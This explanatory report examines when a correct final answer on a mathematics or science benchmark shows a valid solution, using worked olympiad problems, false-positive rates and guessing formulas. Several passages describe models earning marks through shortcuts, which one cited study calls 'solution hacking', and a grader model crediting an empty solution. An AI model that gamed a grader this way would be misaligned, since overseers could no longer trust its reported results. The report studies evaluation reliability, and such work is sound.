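# When a correct final answer is good evidence of a valid solution

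## What final-answer grading assumes

Final-answer grading means marking a solution only by whether its last line matches a stored reference answer. It is the usual way to test how well language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it) solve problems in mathematics and science. A test of this kind, or benchmark, has from a few dozen to several thousand problems, each with a reference answer. The model writes out a solution to each problem, a program compares the end of the solution with the reference answer, and the fraction of matches is the model's accuracy.

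A model can reach a correct final answer by guessing, by searching numerically, by remembering it, or by a faulty argument whose errors cancel. Researchers and companies still commonly treat final-answer accuracy as a measure of reasoning. Whether a correct answer is good evidence of a valid solution depends on the problem, the model, and what "valid" means. Graders need to define "valid" before they can count valid solutions.

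### From a written solution to a mark

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), which introduced the Minerva models, describes a grading procedure that still fits most tests. The model wrote out its working and marked a final answer at the end. The researchers parsed that answer and compared it with the reference using SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra, so that 1/√3 and √3/3 counted as the same number. A solution was graded correct if its final answer matched the reference, whatever the quality of its working. Some later tests extract the answer with fixed rules and others use a second language model, according to *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025). *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) accepts a number within 5% of the reference, and a formula if it is algebraically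 equivalent.

Final-answer grading is attractive mostly because it saves labour and money. To read solutions properly for *Brains vs. Bytes*, Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025) needed seven evaluators, all of whom were former national olympiad medallists or had finished or were working on a relevant PhD. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had physicists look for errors in 237 model solutions, but ran out of resources after 174. A program can mark thousands of final answers at almost no expense. It also gives the same answer the same mark every time, so anyone can rerun the test on next year's model and compare the scores. The method needs a final answer to check, so it can't grade proofs. This was one reason the Minerva researchers left proof questions out of the undergraduate problem set they assembled.

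Treating a final-answer score as a measure of reasoning requires a further assumption. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, point out that model announcements and technical reports routinely present exact-match accuracy as progress in reasoning. *CHAMP* (2024), a paper on a dataset of competition problems, explicitly states the assumption that final-answer accuracy faithfully reflects a model's mathematical ability, and warns that this assumption is weakest when the answer is yes or no. Ren and colleagues phrase the assumption as the belief that a solution with the right answer has used the capability the problem was designed to test.

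This assumption can be reasonable. Even Mahdavi and colleagues, who think grading reasoning by the final answer alone is fundamentally flawed, grant that getting the right answer is indistinguishable from having a provably correct solution on the simpler problems that make up most of GSM8K and MATH, two widely used sets of school mathematics problems. They object to grading contest problems this way, because a good guess can produce the right answer without a proof.

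### One problem, worked through

Problem 4 of the 2002 USA Mathematical Olympiad asks for all functions f from the real numbers to the real numbers such that, for every x and y,

f(x² − y²) = x f(x) − y f(y).

Mahdavi and colleagues use it to illustrate the trouble. In their example, the model suggests testing simple forms, observes that f(x) = kx satisfies the equation, and offers that as the solution. This function does satisfy the equation, since both sides equal kx² − ky². The final answer is also correct, because the solutions are exactly the functions f(x) = kx, with k any real constant. The reply therefore gets full marks under final-answer grading.

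However, the question asked for *all* such functions. Substituting kx shows that these functions satisfy the equation, but the reply contains no argument that rules out others.

Put y = 0. Then f(x²) = x f(x), and the original equation becomes f(x² − y²) = f(x²) − f(y²). Every non-negative number is a square, so f(a − b) = f(a) − f(b) whenever a and b are non-negative. Taking a = b gives f(0) = 0, and taking a = 0 gives f(−b) = −f(b). Replacing a by a + b gives f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b), and the rule for negative numbers extends this to all reals. A function with this property is called additive. Now expand f((x + 1)²) in two ways, once with the rule f(x²) = x f(x) and once by multiplying out the square:

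f((x + 1)²) = (x + 1) f(x + 1) = x f(x) + f(x) + x f(1) + f(1)

f((x + 1)²) = f(x² + 2x + 1) = x f(x) + 2 f(x) + f(1)

The two right-hand sides are equal, so f(x) = x f(1). That is kx with k = f(1), and no other function is possible.

Art of Problem Solving's *2002 USAMO Problems/Problem 4* gives two proofs, both using the additivity of f, and notes that some additive functions are not of the form kx. A solver who proves that f is additive and concludes from that alone that f(x) = kx therefore reaches the right answer by an invalid inference.

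### Four things "valid" can mean

The simplest standard is that no step is false. Yeadon and colleagues applied it by looking for the earliest numbered step that commits to a false claim, and they did not count an omitted proof as a false claim. The reply that tests simple forms meets this standard, and it would still meet it if it added "and there are no others", because that is true. But the full proof above would fail if it ended with the false remark that f(5) = 12 for k = 2, even though no part of the proof depends on that remark.

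Both verdicts reverse if solutions are graded on whether the argument establishes its answer. The proof with the stray remark passes, and the tested forms fail because they leave out the only hard part. Wang and colleagues used a standard close to this one. Their annotators counted skipping essential steps as a defect even when the answer was right, and could disregard minor errors that did not affect the answer.

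"Did not affect the answer" is slightly ambiguous, though. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a solver who computes x = −5 when the correct value is 5, on a question that asks only for |x|. The answer is still correct, but the argument for it depends on a false value, whereas the proof does not depend on the remark about f(5). Mang and colleagues count solutions like this solver's as defective, rightly by this standard.

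How much it takes to establish an answer also depends on the question. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) had a model write deliberately empty solutions, including one to a problem about a boy who has 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks. The solution invokes a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and declares that there are 20 trucks. Sun and colleagues class it as circular. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to grade the solution, it gave full marks after crediting the solution with an equation, t + 2t = 60, that the solution never states. The grade is too generous, but less so than it looks, because the solution does mention that 20, once doubled for the cars, completes the 60, and only one number can pass that check. By contrast, checking that kx satisfies the functional equation doesn't show whether other functions do too.

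Ren and colleagues have a different requirement, that the solution use the skill the problem was meant to test. They call a correct answer reached without that skill "solution hacking", and they judge cases by three questions. Does the shortcut replace an essential step that the problem is there to test? Does it bypass the skill, or is it a legitimate way of exercising it? Does the reasoning establish the answer independently, or only show that a candidate fits some of the constraints? The same technique can be legitimate in one solution and a hack in another. Numerical computation is fine as a check on a derived result, but it is a hack where the problem expected a derivation. A solver may cite an established theorem as an input, but may not declare a formula "known" when the task was to derive it. In the olympiad problem, a solver might prove additivity and then cite, as a known fact, that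 an additive function with f(x²) = x f(x) must be kx. The fact is true and the argument is valid, but the citation replaces the last part of the proof the solver was meant to give.

One of their examples shows how much this standard can differ from the previous one. The problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product it is. The model took the sixth root, tested the odd numbers nearby for primality and multiplied candidates until a product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack, partly because the search verifies only that the candidate matches the product. But a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so here a match proves that the answer is correct. The model skipped the number theory that the problem was supposed to require, but a grader can recognise this only by knowing the purpose of the problem, which reference answers don't include.

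The remaining sense of "valid" is whether the written solution shows how the model actually reached the answer. Nwadike and colleagues call this faithfulness and distinguish it from validity. Proofs for the olympiad problem are public, on the Art of Problem Solving page and on *31st USAMO 2002*, among other places. One model could work the proof out while another recalls "kx" from such a page and composes a proof to fit. If the two texts were identical, reading them couldn't show which model had worked the proof out. Nwadike and colleagues propose changing a step that ought to matter and checking whether the final answer changes with it.

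There is some evidence for this worry. Mang and colleagues made a small model give final answers without any working, and the correct answer was among its 64 leading candidates for between 33% and 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. Sixty-four is a lot of candidates, and the model would still have to choose the right one, but it had some access to answers before writing any argument. A reply can also be faithful and still fail the other standards. The one that tests simple forms and stops may accurately record how the model got to kx.

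In this report, "valid solution" without further qualification means a written argument that establishes its answer, even if it contains slips that the argument does not depend on. Anyone relying on the result needs such an argument, and a competent reader can in principle tell from the text whether a solution provides one. Studies that use a different standard measure something different, and their figures may be higher or lower as a result. For example, a grader who checks strictly for false steps will reject sound proofs that contain harmless slips and accept true assertions made without any argument.

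### False positives and the other three cases

An answer can match the reference or fail to, and the solution above it can be valid or not. For the olympiad problem the four combinations look like this:

| | Valid solution | Invalid solution |
|---|---|---|
| Marked correct | The full proof, ending in f(x) = kx | Simple forms tested, ending in f(x) = kx |
| Marked wrong | The full proof, marked against a faulty reference answer | Simple forms tested, ending in f(x) = x alone |

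A false positive (top right of the table) is a response marked correct whose solution is invalid. The Minerva paper used the term in 2022 for samples with a correct final answer but incomplete or incorrect reasoning. Mang and colleagues give an example involving another functional equation, for a pair of functions f and g on the positive integers. The model tries two candidate pairs, which fail. It then states the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without deriving it, and checks it only for n = 1. To show that there is no other solution, it misreads f applied twice as a square, arrives at n² + 1 = n + 1, remarks that this does not hold for all n, and concludes that its pair is the only solution. Taken at face value, the failure of that equation refutes the pair. The answer matches the reference, so the response gets the same mark as a valid proof.

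The bottom-left cell of the table, for wrong answers reached without an error in the reasoning, should be empty because correct reasoning can't establish a wrong answer. Sun and colleagues build their dataset from the other three combinations and don't name this one. Of the 237 solutions Yeadon and colleagues counted, 130 had a correct answer and no false step, 24 had a correct answer and a false step, and 83 had a wrong answer, all with an error in the reasoning.

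That result came after extensive cleaning of the data. The questions were physics problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions. Of the 99 that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely, 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. Another question, on metal fatigue, had a reference answer that assumed 10⁷ load cycles, although 10⁶ is an equally standard choice. Under the original answer key, a model could reason soundly and still be marked wrong. Final-answer grading can therefore err against a model as well as in its favour, although an unexpected wrong mark at least gives someone a reason to check the solution.

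The 130 clean solutions and the 24 flawed ones count the same towards accuracy. The share of each in a score depends on how often the solver produces valid solutions and how often its invalid ones still reach the right answer.

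## How to calculate the chance that a correct answer came from a valid solution

Zukerman's *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2000), a textbook for electrical engineers, has a homework exercise that contains most of this calculation. A student answering a multiple-choice question with four options knows the right one with probability 0.8 and otherwise picks at random, with a one in four chance of being right. The task is to find the probability that a student who marks the right option knew it.

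Over 100 such questions, the student knows 80 answers, guesses at the other 20 and gets 5 of those right. The probability that a correct answer came from knowledge is therefore 80/85, or 0.94. A student who knows the answer with probability 0.2 gets 20 right from knowledge and another 20 by guessing, so the probability is 0.5. For a student who knows half the answers, it is 0.8. The question is equally easy to guess in all three cases, so the strength of a correct answer as evidence also depends on how likely the student was to know it.

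### The formula and its odds form

For written solutions, replace "knows the answer" with "writes a valid solution". The valid share, v, is the fraction of a solver's attempts that are valid solutions. Let s be the chance that the grader marks a valid solution correct. The lucky rate, g, is the chance that an attempt without a valid solution still ends in the answer the grader accepts. Every correct mark goes either to a valid solution or to an invalid one, so the accuracy A is the sum of two parts:

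A = v·s + (1 − v)·g

The first part as a fraction of the whole is the probability that a solution is valid, given that the grader marked it correct:

P(valid | correct) = v·s / (v·s + (1 − v)·g)

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is easier to see what the evidence contributes if the probabilities become odds. Before anyone looks at the answer, the odds that a solution is valid are v to (1 − v). Afterwards they are

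v/(1 − v) × s/g

The multiplier s/g is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a correct answer is after a valid solution than after an invalid one. For the four-option question, it is 1/0.25, or 4. The student who knows 80% of the answers starts at odds of 4 to 1 and ends at 16 to 1, which is again a probability of 0.94. The student who knows 20% starts at 1 to 4 and ends at 1 to 1, or a probability of 0.5.

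A high likelihood ratio isn't enough to make a valid solution likely if the starting odds are very low. In the exercise just before this one, Zukerman describes a medical test that detects a disease 99% of the time and gives a false alarm for 2% of healthy people, so its likelihood ratio is almost 50. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has it with a probability of only 0.005. Among patients referred by a doctor, 30% have the disease, and a positive result raises the probability to about 0.95. Similarly, if a model hardly ever produces valid solutions to some set of problems, most of its attempts that pass a test will have passed by luck, even if the test is quite hard to pass that way.

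### Working back from a score

Usually nobody has counted the valid solutions, and accuracy is the only number available. If the grader marks every valid solution correct, so that s = 1, then A = v + (1 − v)·g. Solving for v gives

v = (A − g) / (1 − g)

Valid solutions then account for v out of the A correct answers, so

P(valid | correct) = v/A = (A − g) / (A·(1 − g))

Suppose a model gets a quarter of the problems right. If the lucky rate is 0.001, the probability that a correct answer came from a valid solution is 0.997. If the lucky rate is 0.1, that probability falls to 0.67, so a third of the correct answers are false positives. On a harder test, where the model scores 5% and the lucky rate is 0.04, the probability is 0.21.

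When g and A are both small, the fraction of correct answers that are false positives is roughly g/A. A lucky rate of 0.001 is negligible if a model scores 25%, but if it scores 0.2%, about half of its correct answers are lucky. Errors in g also matter most when scores are low. At 5% accuracy, raising the assumed g from 0.03 to 0.045 lowers the probability that a correct answer came from a valid solution from 0.41 to 0.10. Smith and White report that guess-corrected measures of how much students learn between two tests are also sensitive to a wrong guess probability. If the assumed g is larger than A, the formula gives a negative v, which means that either the assumption is wrong or the sample is too small.

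The formula for v is much older than language models, and examiners know it as the correction for guessing, or formula scoring. Frary's *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests* describes it as subtracting a proportion of the wrong answers from the number of right ones. With five options, four random guesses fail for every one that succeeds, so the number of lucky guesses is estimated as a quarter of the number of wrong answers. A candidate with 60 right and 40 wrong probably got 10 of the 60 by guessing and knew the other 50. The formula gives the same result, (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5. In *A Note on the Validity of Scores Corrected for Guessing*, Lord (1950) compared the number right minus a quarter of the number wrong with the plain number right, on a test taken by first-year midshipmen at the US Naval Academy.

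Formula scoring also comes with instructions to leave a question blank rather than guess among all the options, though Frary notes that candidates should still guess when they can rule some out. Tests of language models rarely give them a reason to leave a question blank. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems documented in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Under its instructions, a wrong answer and a missing answer both score zero, and a model that has used 660,000 tokens (short pieces of text) without answering must submit an answer in its next message. This is a sensible way to get an answer before the model runs out of tokens, but it also means that some submissions will be guesses.

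### Blind guesses and shortcuts

For a multiple-choice question, 1 divided by the number of options is a fair first estimate of g. It is tempting to reason the same way about open answers: if the answer could be any integer from 0 to 999, then g should be about 0.001. But this is only the blind-guess rate, b, the chance of hitting the answer knowing nothing except its format and which answers are common. A solver can also take a shortcut, meaning a procedure that tends to produce the right answer without establishing it, such as computing a few small cases and extending the pattern. If u is the share of invalid attempts that use a shortcut, and c is the shortcut's success rate, then

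g = (1 − u)·b + u·c

The format and the choice of answers mostly determine b, while u and c depend on the problem and the solver's strengths. Suppose b = 0.001, 30% of invalid attempts use a shortcut, and the shortcut works half the time. Then g = 0.0007 + 0.15 = 0.1507. Almost all of this comes from the shortcut, so making the answer a thousand times harder to guess would only reduce g to 0.1500.

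The likelihood ratio in this example is about 6.6, but it would be 1,000 if invalid attempts could reach the correct answer only by blind guessing. A correct three-digit answer to an open question is here about as informative as a correct answer to a multiple-choice question with six or seven options. The values of u and c are made up, but they don't have to be large to matter. If only 2% of invalid attempts used a shortcut that worked half the time, g would be about 0.011, more than ten times the blind-guess rate.

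The table compares the two cases for a weak, a middling and a strong solver, with s = 1.

| Valid share v | Accuracy, blind guesses only (g = 0.001) | P(valid given correct) | Accuracy, with shortcuts (g ≈ 0.15) | P(valid given correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.021 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.201 | 0.996 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.9998 | 0.83 | 0.96 |

Shortcuts hardly matter for the strong solver, because few of its attempts are invalid. The weak solver, however, scores 17% while solving only 2% of the problems, so seven out of eight of its correct answers are false positives. Shortcuts also bring the scores closer together. The middling solver produces ten times as many valid solutions as the weak one but has less than twice its accuracy, so comparing their scores would badly understate the difference.

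### Guessing in models of human test-takers

Educational measurement has had models with a lucky rate in them for more than half a century. In the three-parameter logistic model, which Allan Birnbaum introduced in 1968, the chance that a candidate answers a question correctly is

γ + (1 − γ)·L, where L = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − δ)))

Here θ is the candidate's ability, δ is the difficulty of the question, α sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability, and γ is the guessing parameter. L is close to 0 for a very weak candidate and close to 1 for a very strong one, so γ is the floor that the chance of success approaches as ability falls. Replacing L with v and γ with g gives the formula A = g + (1 − g)·v. Pashley (1991) explains in *An Alternative Three-Parameter Logistic Item Response Model* that Birnbaum's model adds this floor by linearly transforming the version without guessing.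 A candidate whose ability matches the difficulty has L = 0.5, and on a question with γ = 0.25 succeeds with probability 0.625.

According to van der Linden, in *Unidimensional Logistic Response Models*, estimates of γ from real data are usually slightly lower than 1 divided by the number of options, the value expected from random guessing, because people who don't know the answer don't pick completely at random. Presumably some of the wrong options attract them. He also criticises setting γ to zero where people are clearly guessing, and says that some value above zero would be easier to defend. Reading a final-answer score directly as the share of problems a model can solve also sets the lucky rate to zero.

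The other ancestor keeps track of a single student over time. Corbett and Anderson (1992), in *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor*, studied a program that teaches people to write short pieces of code in Lisp, a programming language. The tutor assumes that a student has either learned or not learned each of the rules that the exercises need. A student who hasn't learned a rule may still get the step right, with probability G (a guess), and a student who has learned it may get the step wrong, with probability S (a slip). If L is now the tutor's current estimate that the student has learned the rule, then after a correct step it becomes

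L·(1 − S) / (L·(1 − S) + (1 − L)·G)

*Modeling Student Knowledge* (Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto, 2000) gives this update in full. It is the formula for P(valid | correct), with 1 − S in place of s. The tutor then accounts for the chance T that the student learned the rule during the step, by adding T times the probability that the student did not already know it. With L = 0.4, S = 0.1, G = 0.2 and T = 0.1, a correct step raises the estimate to 0.75, and the adjustment for learning raises it to 0.775. A wrong step would instead lower it to about 0.08, or 0.17 after the adjustment. Three correct steps in a row raise it to 0.99, above the 0.95 at which the tutor counts the rule as mastered and stops setting exercises on it.

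People who fit this model to data have to stop G and S from growing too large. The course notes *KT Learning Lab 1* list several proposed limits. The most basic, from Joe Beck, is that G and S must add up to less than 1, which is the same as requiring s to be greater than g, or the likelihood ratio to be above 1. If G and S add up to more than 1, a correct answer counts as evidence that the student doesn't know the rule. The notes call such a model degenerate. It makes no sense for a student working through exercises, but it can be accurate for a test with mistakes in its answer key, as the last part of this section explains.

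### What goes wrong with language models

Both models give each question or rule one guess rate for everyone. Wright (1995), in *A Critique of 3-PL IRT Estimation*, objected that this imposes a guessing parameter on all human candidates "whether they guess or not". Corbett and Anderson varied the guess rate by rule but not by student, and suspected that this made them misjudge some students. Corbett and colleagues later gave each student a personal weight for each of the four parameters.

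For language models the problem is worse, because the skills that make shortcuts work improve along with everything else. A newer model may be better at spotting patterns, may have seen more published answers, and may be able to run code. Suppose an older model has v = 0.1 and g = 0.02, so it scores 12%. A newer one writes no more valid solutions but takes more shortcuts, which raises g to 0.15 and its score to 23.5%. Someone who corrects the new score with the old lucky rate will conclude that the model solves 22% of the problems and that 93% of its correct answers come from valid solutions. The true figures are 10% and 43%. An estimate of g therefore applies to one model working on one set of problems with one set of tools, and reusing it after any of these has changed is risky.

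The lucky rate also varies within a test, which can make an average misleading. Suppose a model validly solves 80% of the problems in the easier half of a test and gets the rest of that half wrong. It solves none of the harder half, but a shortcut gives it the right answer 30% of the time. Its accuracy on the whole test is 55%, and 73% of its correct answers come from valid solutions. But that share is 100% on the easier half and 0% on the harder half, which is often the half people most want to know about.

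Another objection is to the assumption that test-takers either know the answer or guess at random, which Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, calls "usually totally implausible". An earlier review, *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions*, also lists partial knowledge and the ability to eliminate options among the things that weaken the mathematical model. I think the general formula still holds, as long as v counts solutions and not states of knowledge.

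Every attempt is either valid or invalid, because a written solution either establishes its answer or doesn't, even if its author only partly understood the problem. But partial understanding means we can't calculate g from the number of possible answers. An invalid attempt may contain most of a proof, and it will reach the right answer far more often than a random guess.

In general, g can't be estimated from the scores alone. An accuracy of 25% fits v = 0.25 with no luck at all, v = 0.17 with g = 0.1, and v = 0 with g = 0.25. Data from many candidates and many questions may not resolve this. In *On interpreting the model parameters for the three parameter logistic model*, Maris and Bechger (2009) imagine two analysts studying a test that has fewer very low scores than expected. One concludes that nobody guesses and that very weak students never sat the test, while the other concludes that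 students guess. Maris and Bechger show that the two models predict exactly the same pattern of right and wrong answers, so no amount of this data could show which analyst is correct.

They compare this to drawing a ball from one of two urns and recording only its colour, which isn't enough to work out how many red balls each urn holds. The remedy is to record which urn the ball came from as well. For an exam, they suggest letting candidates say that they don't know. For a language model, the equivalent of recording the urn is to read the solutions and count how many invalid ones end in the right answer.

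Corbett and Anderson also found something close to a shortcut. Early exercises in the Lisp course use only simple lists, so students can get them right with an everyday idea of a list. That idea fails in later exercises, which put lists inside other lists. Corbett and Anderson split the students into two groups by their results on a final quiz. The groups had performed similarly on the early rules, but the group with the higher quiz scores had generally done better on the later ones. They take this as a sign that some students had learned rules other than the intended ones. The tutor could track only whether students handled the symbols correctly, not whether they understood what they were doing.

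### Valid solutions marked wrong

So far s has been 1, apart from the student's slips. In practice a valid solution can lose its mark in several ways. The model may derive the right value and copy it out wrongly, or the program that compares answers may fail to recognise an equivalent form. On FrontierMath, the model has to submit its answer as a Python function that returns the right type of object and runs in at most 30 seconds, according to Epoch AI. A model with a sound derivation can still write a function that is too slow. With s below 1, the formulas for working back from a score become

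v = (A − g) / (s − g)

P(valid | correct) = s·(A − g) / (A·(s − g))

A moderate loss of this kind only slightly weakens a correct answer as evidence of a valid solution. With v = 0.2 and g = 0.1, lowering s from 1 to 0.9 reduces the probability of a valid solution from 0.71 to 0.69. The loss does more to weaken a wrong answer as evidence of an invalid solution, especially when the solver is good. With v = 0.8, g = 0.1 and s = 0.9, 31% of the attempts marked wrong are valid solutions. The same trade-off arises in tests for people. In *Learning Sequences*, Eppstein (2008) says that careless mistakes matter much more than lucky guesses in designing assessments for ALEKS, a tutoring system, because its questions make lucky guesses very rare.

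If the reference answer is wrong, s is zero, because a valid solution reaches the true answer and so can't match a false one. An invalid solution can still match, since the solver may make the same mistake as the person who wrote the question or remember the published answer. The likelihood ratio s/g is then zero, so a match proves that the solution is invalid. Suppose a solver produces valid solutions to such a problem half the time, and 20% of its invalid solutions match the false reference. The probability that a solution is valid falls from 0.5 to 0 if its answer matches and rises to 0.56 if it doesn't.

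An ambiguous question is a less extreme case. The reference answer to the metal fatigue problem in Humanity's Last Exam assumes one of two equally standard values, so a valid solution matches if it happens to assume the same value. If half of the valid solutions do, s is 0.5, and a match is still evidence of validity if g is below 0.5.

Wrong reference answers are common enough on difficult tests to affect the scores. Yeadon and colleagues found 16 defective references among 99 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. After dropping some questions, they used corrected answers for 14 of the remaining 79. Each question had three model solutions, so grading with the original key would have meant comparing 42 of the 237 solutions with an answer that the reviewers rejected. These were all text-only physics questions that needed several steps of reasoning, so the error rate may well be different in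 the rest of the exam.

FrontierMath also had errors in 42% of its problems, which Epoch AI addressed in a second version released in June 2026. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. The changelog doesn't separate wrong reference answers from other faults, such as unclear problem statements, so the share of wrong answers in the key may be lower than 42%.

Wrong reference answers usually lower a model's score without making its correct answers much less trustworthy. Suppose that 16% of the reference answers on a test are wrong, that the model solves 80% of the problems, and that lucky answers are negligible. The model scores 67%, and practically all of its answers marked correct have valid solutions, but so do 39% of those marked wrong.

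This changes when the score gets close to the limit. A model that wrote only valid solutions would score 84% on the same test. A model that scores 90% must have matched a wrong reference answer on at least 6% of the problems, so at least one in fifteen of its answers marked correct is a false positive.

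## How easily the answer can be guessed

The AIME, an American school contest often used to test language models, accepts only integers from 0 to 999. Picking one of these N = 1,000 answers at random gives a blind-guess rate b of 1/N, or 0.001. But if some answers are more common than others, a blind guesser who knows which ones can do better than 1/N.

### The effective number of answers

Suppose that on a test with the same format, 2 is the answer to 5.5% of the problems, each of the other 99 integers below 100 is the answer to 0.5%, and each of the 900 three-digit integers is the answer to 0.05%. A blind guesser does best by naming the most common answer every time. If pᵢ is the share of problems with answer i, the guesser's success rate is the largest pᵢ, which here is 0.055.

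Another guesser knows the same shares but draws answers in proportion to them, saying 2 on 5.5% of the problems and so on. This guesser names answer i with probability pᵢ, and answer i is correct with probability pᵢ, so the success rate is the sum of the squares:

0.055² + 99 × 0.005² + 900 × 0.0005² = 0.0057

Dividing 1 by either rate gives an effective number of answers, meaning how many equally likely answers would be just as hard to guess.

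| Guesser | Chance of a correct answer | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Picks any integer from 0 to 999 at random | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Draws from the known shares | 0.0057 | 175 |
| Always answers 2 | 0.055 | 18 |

The sum of squares never exceeds the largest share. The sum may describe a language model better, since models usually sample their output, but the largest share is the safer upper bound on b.

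In real answer keys, too, some answers are more common than others. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, counted how often each reference answer occurs in 7,399 training problems from MATH. A program that always answered "2" would score 2.69%, which corresponds to an effective number of 37. The ten most common answers cover 20.6% of the problems, so a program that could try all ten on every problem would score 20.6%. The paper mistakenly gives this as the score for picking one of the ten at random, which would be about 2.1%.

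About a quarter of the answers in this set are integers from −10 to 10, and the paper puts the guess rate for these at 1/21, or 4.8%. However, 11% of these integers are 2, so someone who knows only that the answer is in this range can be right more than twice as often by guessing 2.

The best blind strategy is easy to overlook. One part of *CyberSOCEval* (2025), a test of how well models analyse computer attacks, has 588 questions with six options each, any number of which may be right. The paper estimates that a random guesser would score between 1.74% and 2.90%. The lower figure assumes the guesser first picks at random how many options to tick, and the higher one assumes the guesser always ticks two, the most common number of right options. But 201 of the questions have exactly one right option, so a guesser who always ticks one at random should score 201/588 × 1/6, or 5.7%. This beats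 ticking two, even though more questions have two right options, because there are only six ways to tick one option and fifteen ways to tick two.

### What makes an answer easier to guess

A model that always gives the more common answer to a set of yes/no questions will be right at least half the time. In *Large Language Models and Mathematical Reasoning Failures*, Boye and Moëll (2025) tested eight models on 50 word problems that required no more than high-school mathematics. Boye, an experienced teacher, graded all 400 responses by hand. The final answer was correct in 211 responses, but the solution was wrong in 21 of those, or 10%. Boye and Moëll explain that some of their questions begin "Is it possible to…", and a model can correctly answer no for a bad reason.

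The models tested included GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Newer models have long since surpassed them, so these rates are out of date, but yes/no questions are still just as easy to guess.

The problem that produced the most false positives asks whether the numbers 1 to 12 can be placed on the edges of a cube, one on each, so that the four edges of every face have the same sum, and if so, what that sum is. Every edge belongs to two faces, so the six face sums add up to 2 × 78 = 156, and each would have to be 26. All but one of the models got this far. This proves that the sum must be 26 if an arrangement exists, but a solution also has to show that one exists. Several models concluded that one does just because 156 is divisible by 6.

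That inference is invalid. The numbers 1 to 11 and 1,002 add up to 1,068, so by the same argument every face would have to total 356. The division is again exact, but no labelling works, because any face that includes the edge labelled 1,002 exceeds 356. Only one model, o3-mini, solved the original problem completely. A solver who simply assumed "yes" could calculate the sum, so asking for it only made the answer look harder to guess.

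Open answers may also have fewer plausible candidates than their format suggests. Suppose a problem asks for the number of ordered pairs of different integers (x, y) that satisfy some condition, and swapping x and y doesn't affect whether the condition holds. Then (y, x) is a solution whenever (x, y) is, so the answer is even. If there are also obviously at most 100 pairs, only 51 candidates remain, and a random guess among them is right about 2% of the time. The guesser has read the problem, so the guess isn't strictly blind, but they still have no argument for the answer.

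Models seem to narrow the candidates in a similar way. Mang and colleagues list some of the answers their small model proposed when it had to answer AIME problems without any working. For a problem about a triangle whose circumscribed circle has radius 13, where the correct answer is 468, 12 of the 13 candidates they list are multiples of 13. There are only 76 positive multiples of 13 below 1,000.

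Problem-setters also like neat answers. In *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, which presents a set of research-level physics problems, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) warn that elegant results in physics are often 0, 1/2 or π, whatever the system or derivation. Some quantities are the same for many systems with different microscopic details, so a solver could analyse the wrong system and still get the right value.

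A generous numerical tolerance also makes guessing easier. If a grader applied the 5% tolerance that Ren and colleagues allow to integers from 0 to 999, a guess of 949 would match every reference answer from 904 to 998. If all the integers were equally likely, that guess would succeed 9.5% of the time, compared with 0.1% if the match had to be exact.

For physical quantities, it is more natural to assume that answers are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that one between 1 and 2 is as likely as one between 2 and 4. *Benford's Law* (2013) gives some support for this. It reports that the leading digits of answers to end-of-chapter textbook questions follow Benford's law, under which about 30% of numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. An even logarithmic spread produces the same pattern. If a solver knows only that the answer lies between two neighbouring powers of ten, such as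 1 and 10, a single well-placed guess has a 4.3% chance of being accepted with a 5% tolerance, and a 0.9% chance with a 1% tolerance.

Finally, a problem may merge several quantities into one answer. When the natural answer to a contest problem is a fraction m/n in lowest terms, solvers often have to give m + n instead, so that the answer is an integer. If the correct probability is 9/20, the reference answer is 29. A solver who wrongly arrives at 7/22 also answers 29 and gets the mark. There are 14 fractions between 0 and 1 with this sum, from 1/28 to 14/15, so 13 wrong probabilities would pass. There are 1,521 fractions in lowest terms between 0 and 1 with m + n no greater than 100, but they give only 98 different sums. Merging can never make an answer harder to guess, because anyone who guesses the original fraction also gets the right sum. It is unnecessary if the grader can compare fractions.

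### What makes an answer harder to guess

Often the easiest way to make an answer harder to guess is to ask for the same quantity at a larger size. There are 5 ways to cover a 2 × 4 board with dominoes, and 5 is easy to guess. For a 2 × 30 board there are 1,346,269 ways, a number nobody will guess by chance. Structured answers such as matrices, long lists and formulas with parameters are also hard to guess. Most answers in CritPt contain at least one quantity specific to the system being studied, given as a decimal to several places, a large integer or a symbolic expression.

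Asking for several things at once also helps, because the guess rates of independent parts multiply. If each of two numbers has a guess rate of 5%, the guess rate for both is 0.25%. When Zhu and colleagues can't avoid a yes/no question, they ask a set of related ones and give credit only if every answer is right. Four such questions would have a guess rate of 6.25% if yes and no were equally common and the questions were independent.

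These conditions often fail. Exams in Vietnam include questions made up of four true-or-false statements, and *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) finds that the most common of the 16 possible answer patterns is correct 14.5% of the time. The effective number of answers is therefore about 7. In the extreme case, the second part of an answer is always the square of the first, and asking for it adds no protection against guessing.

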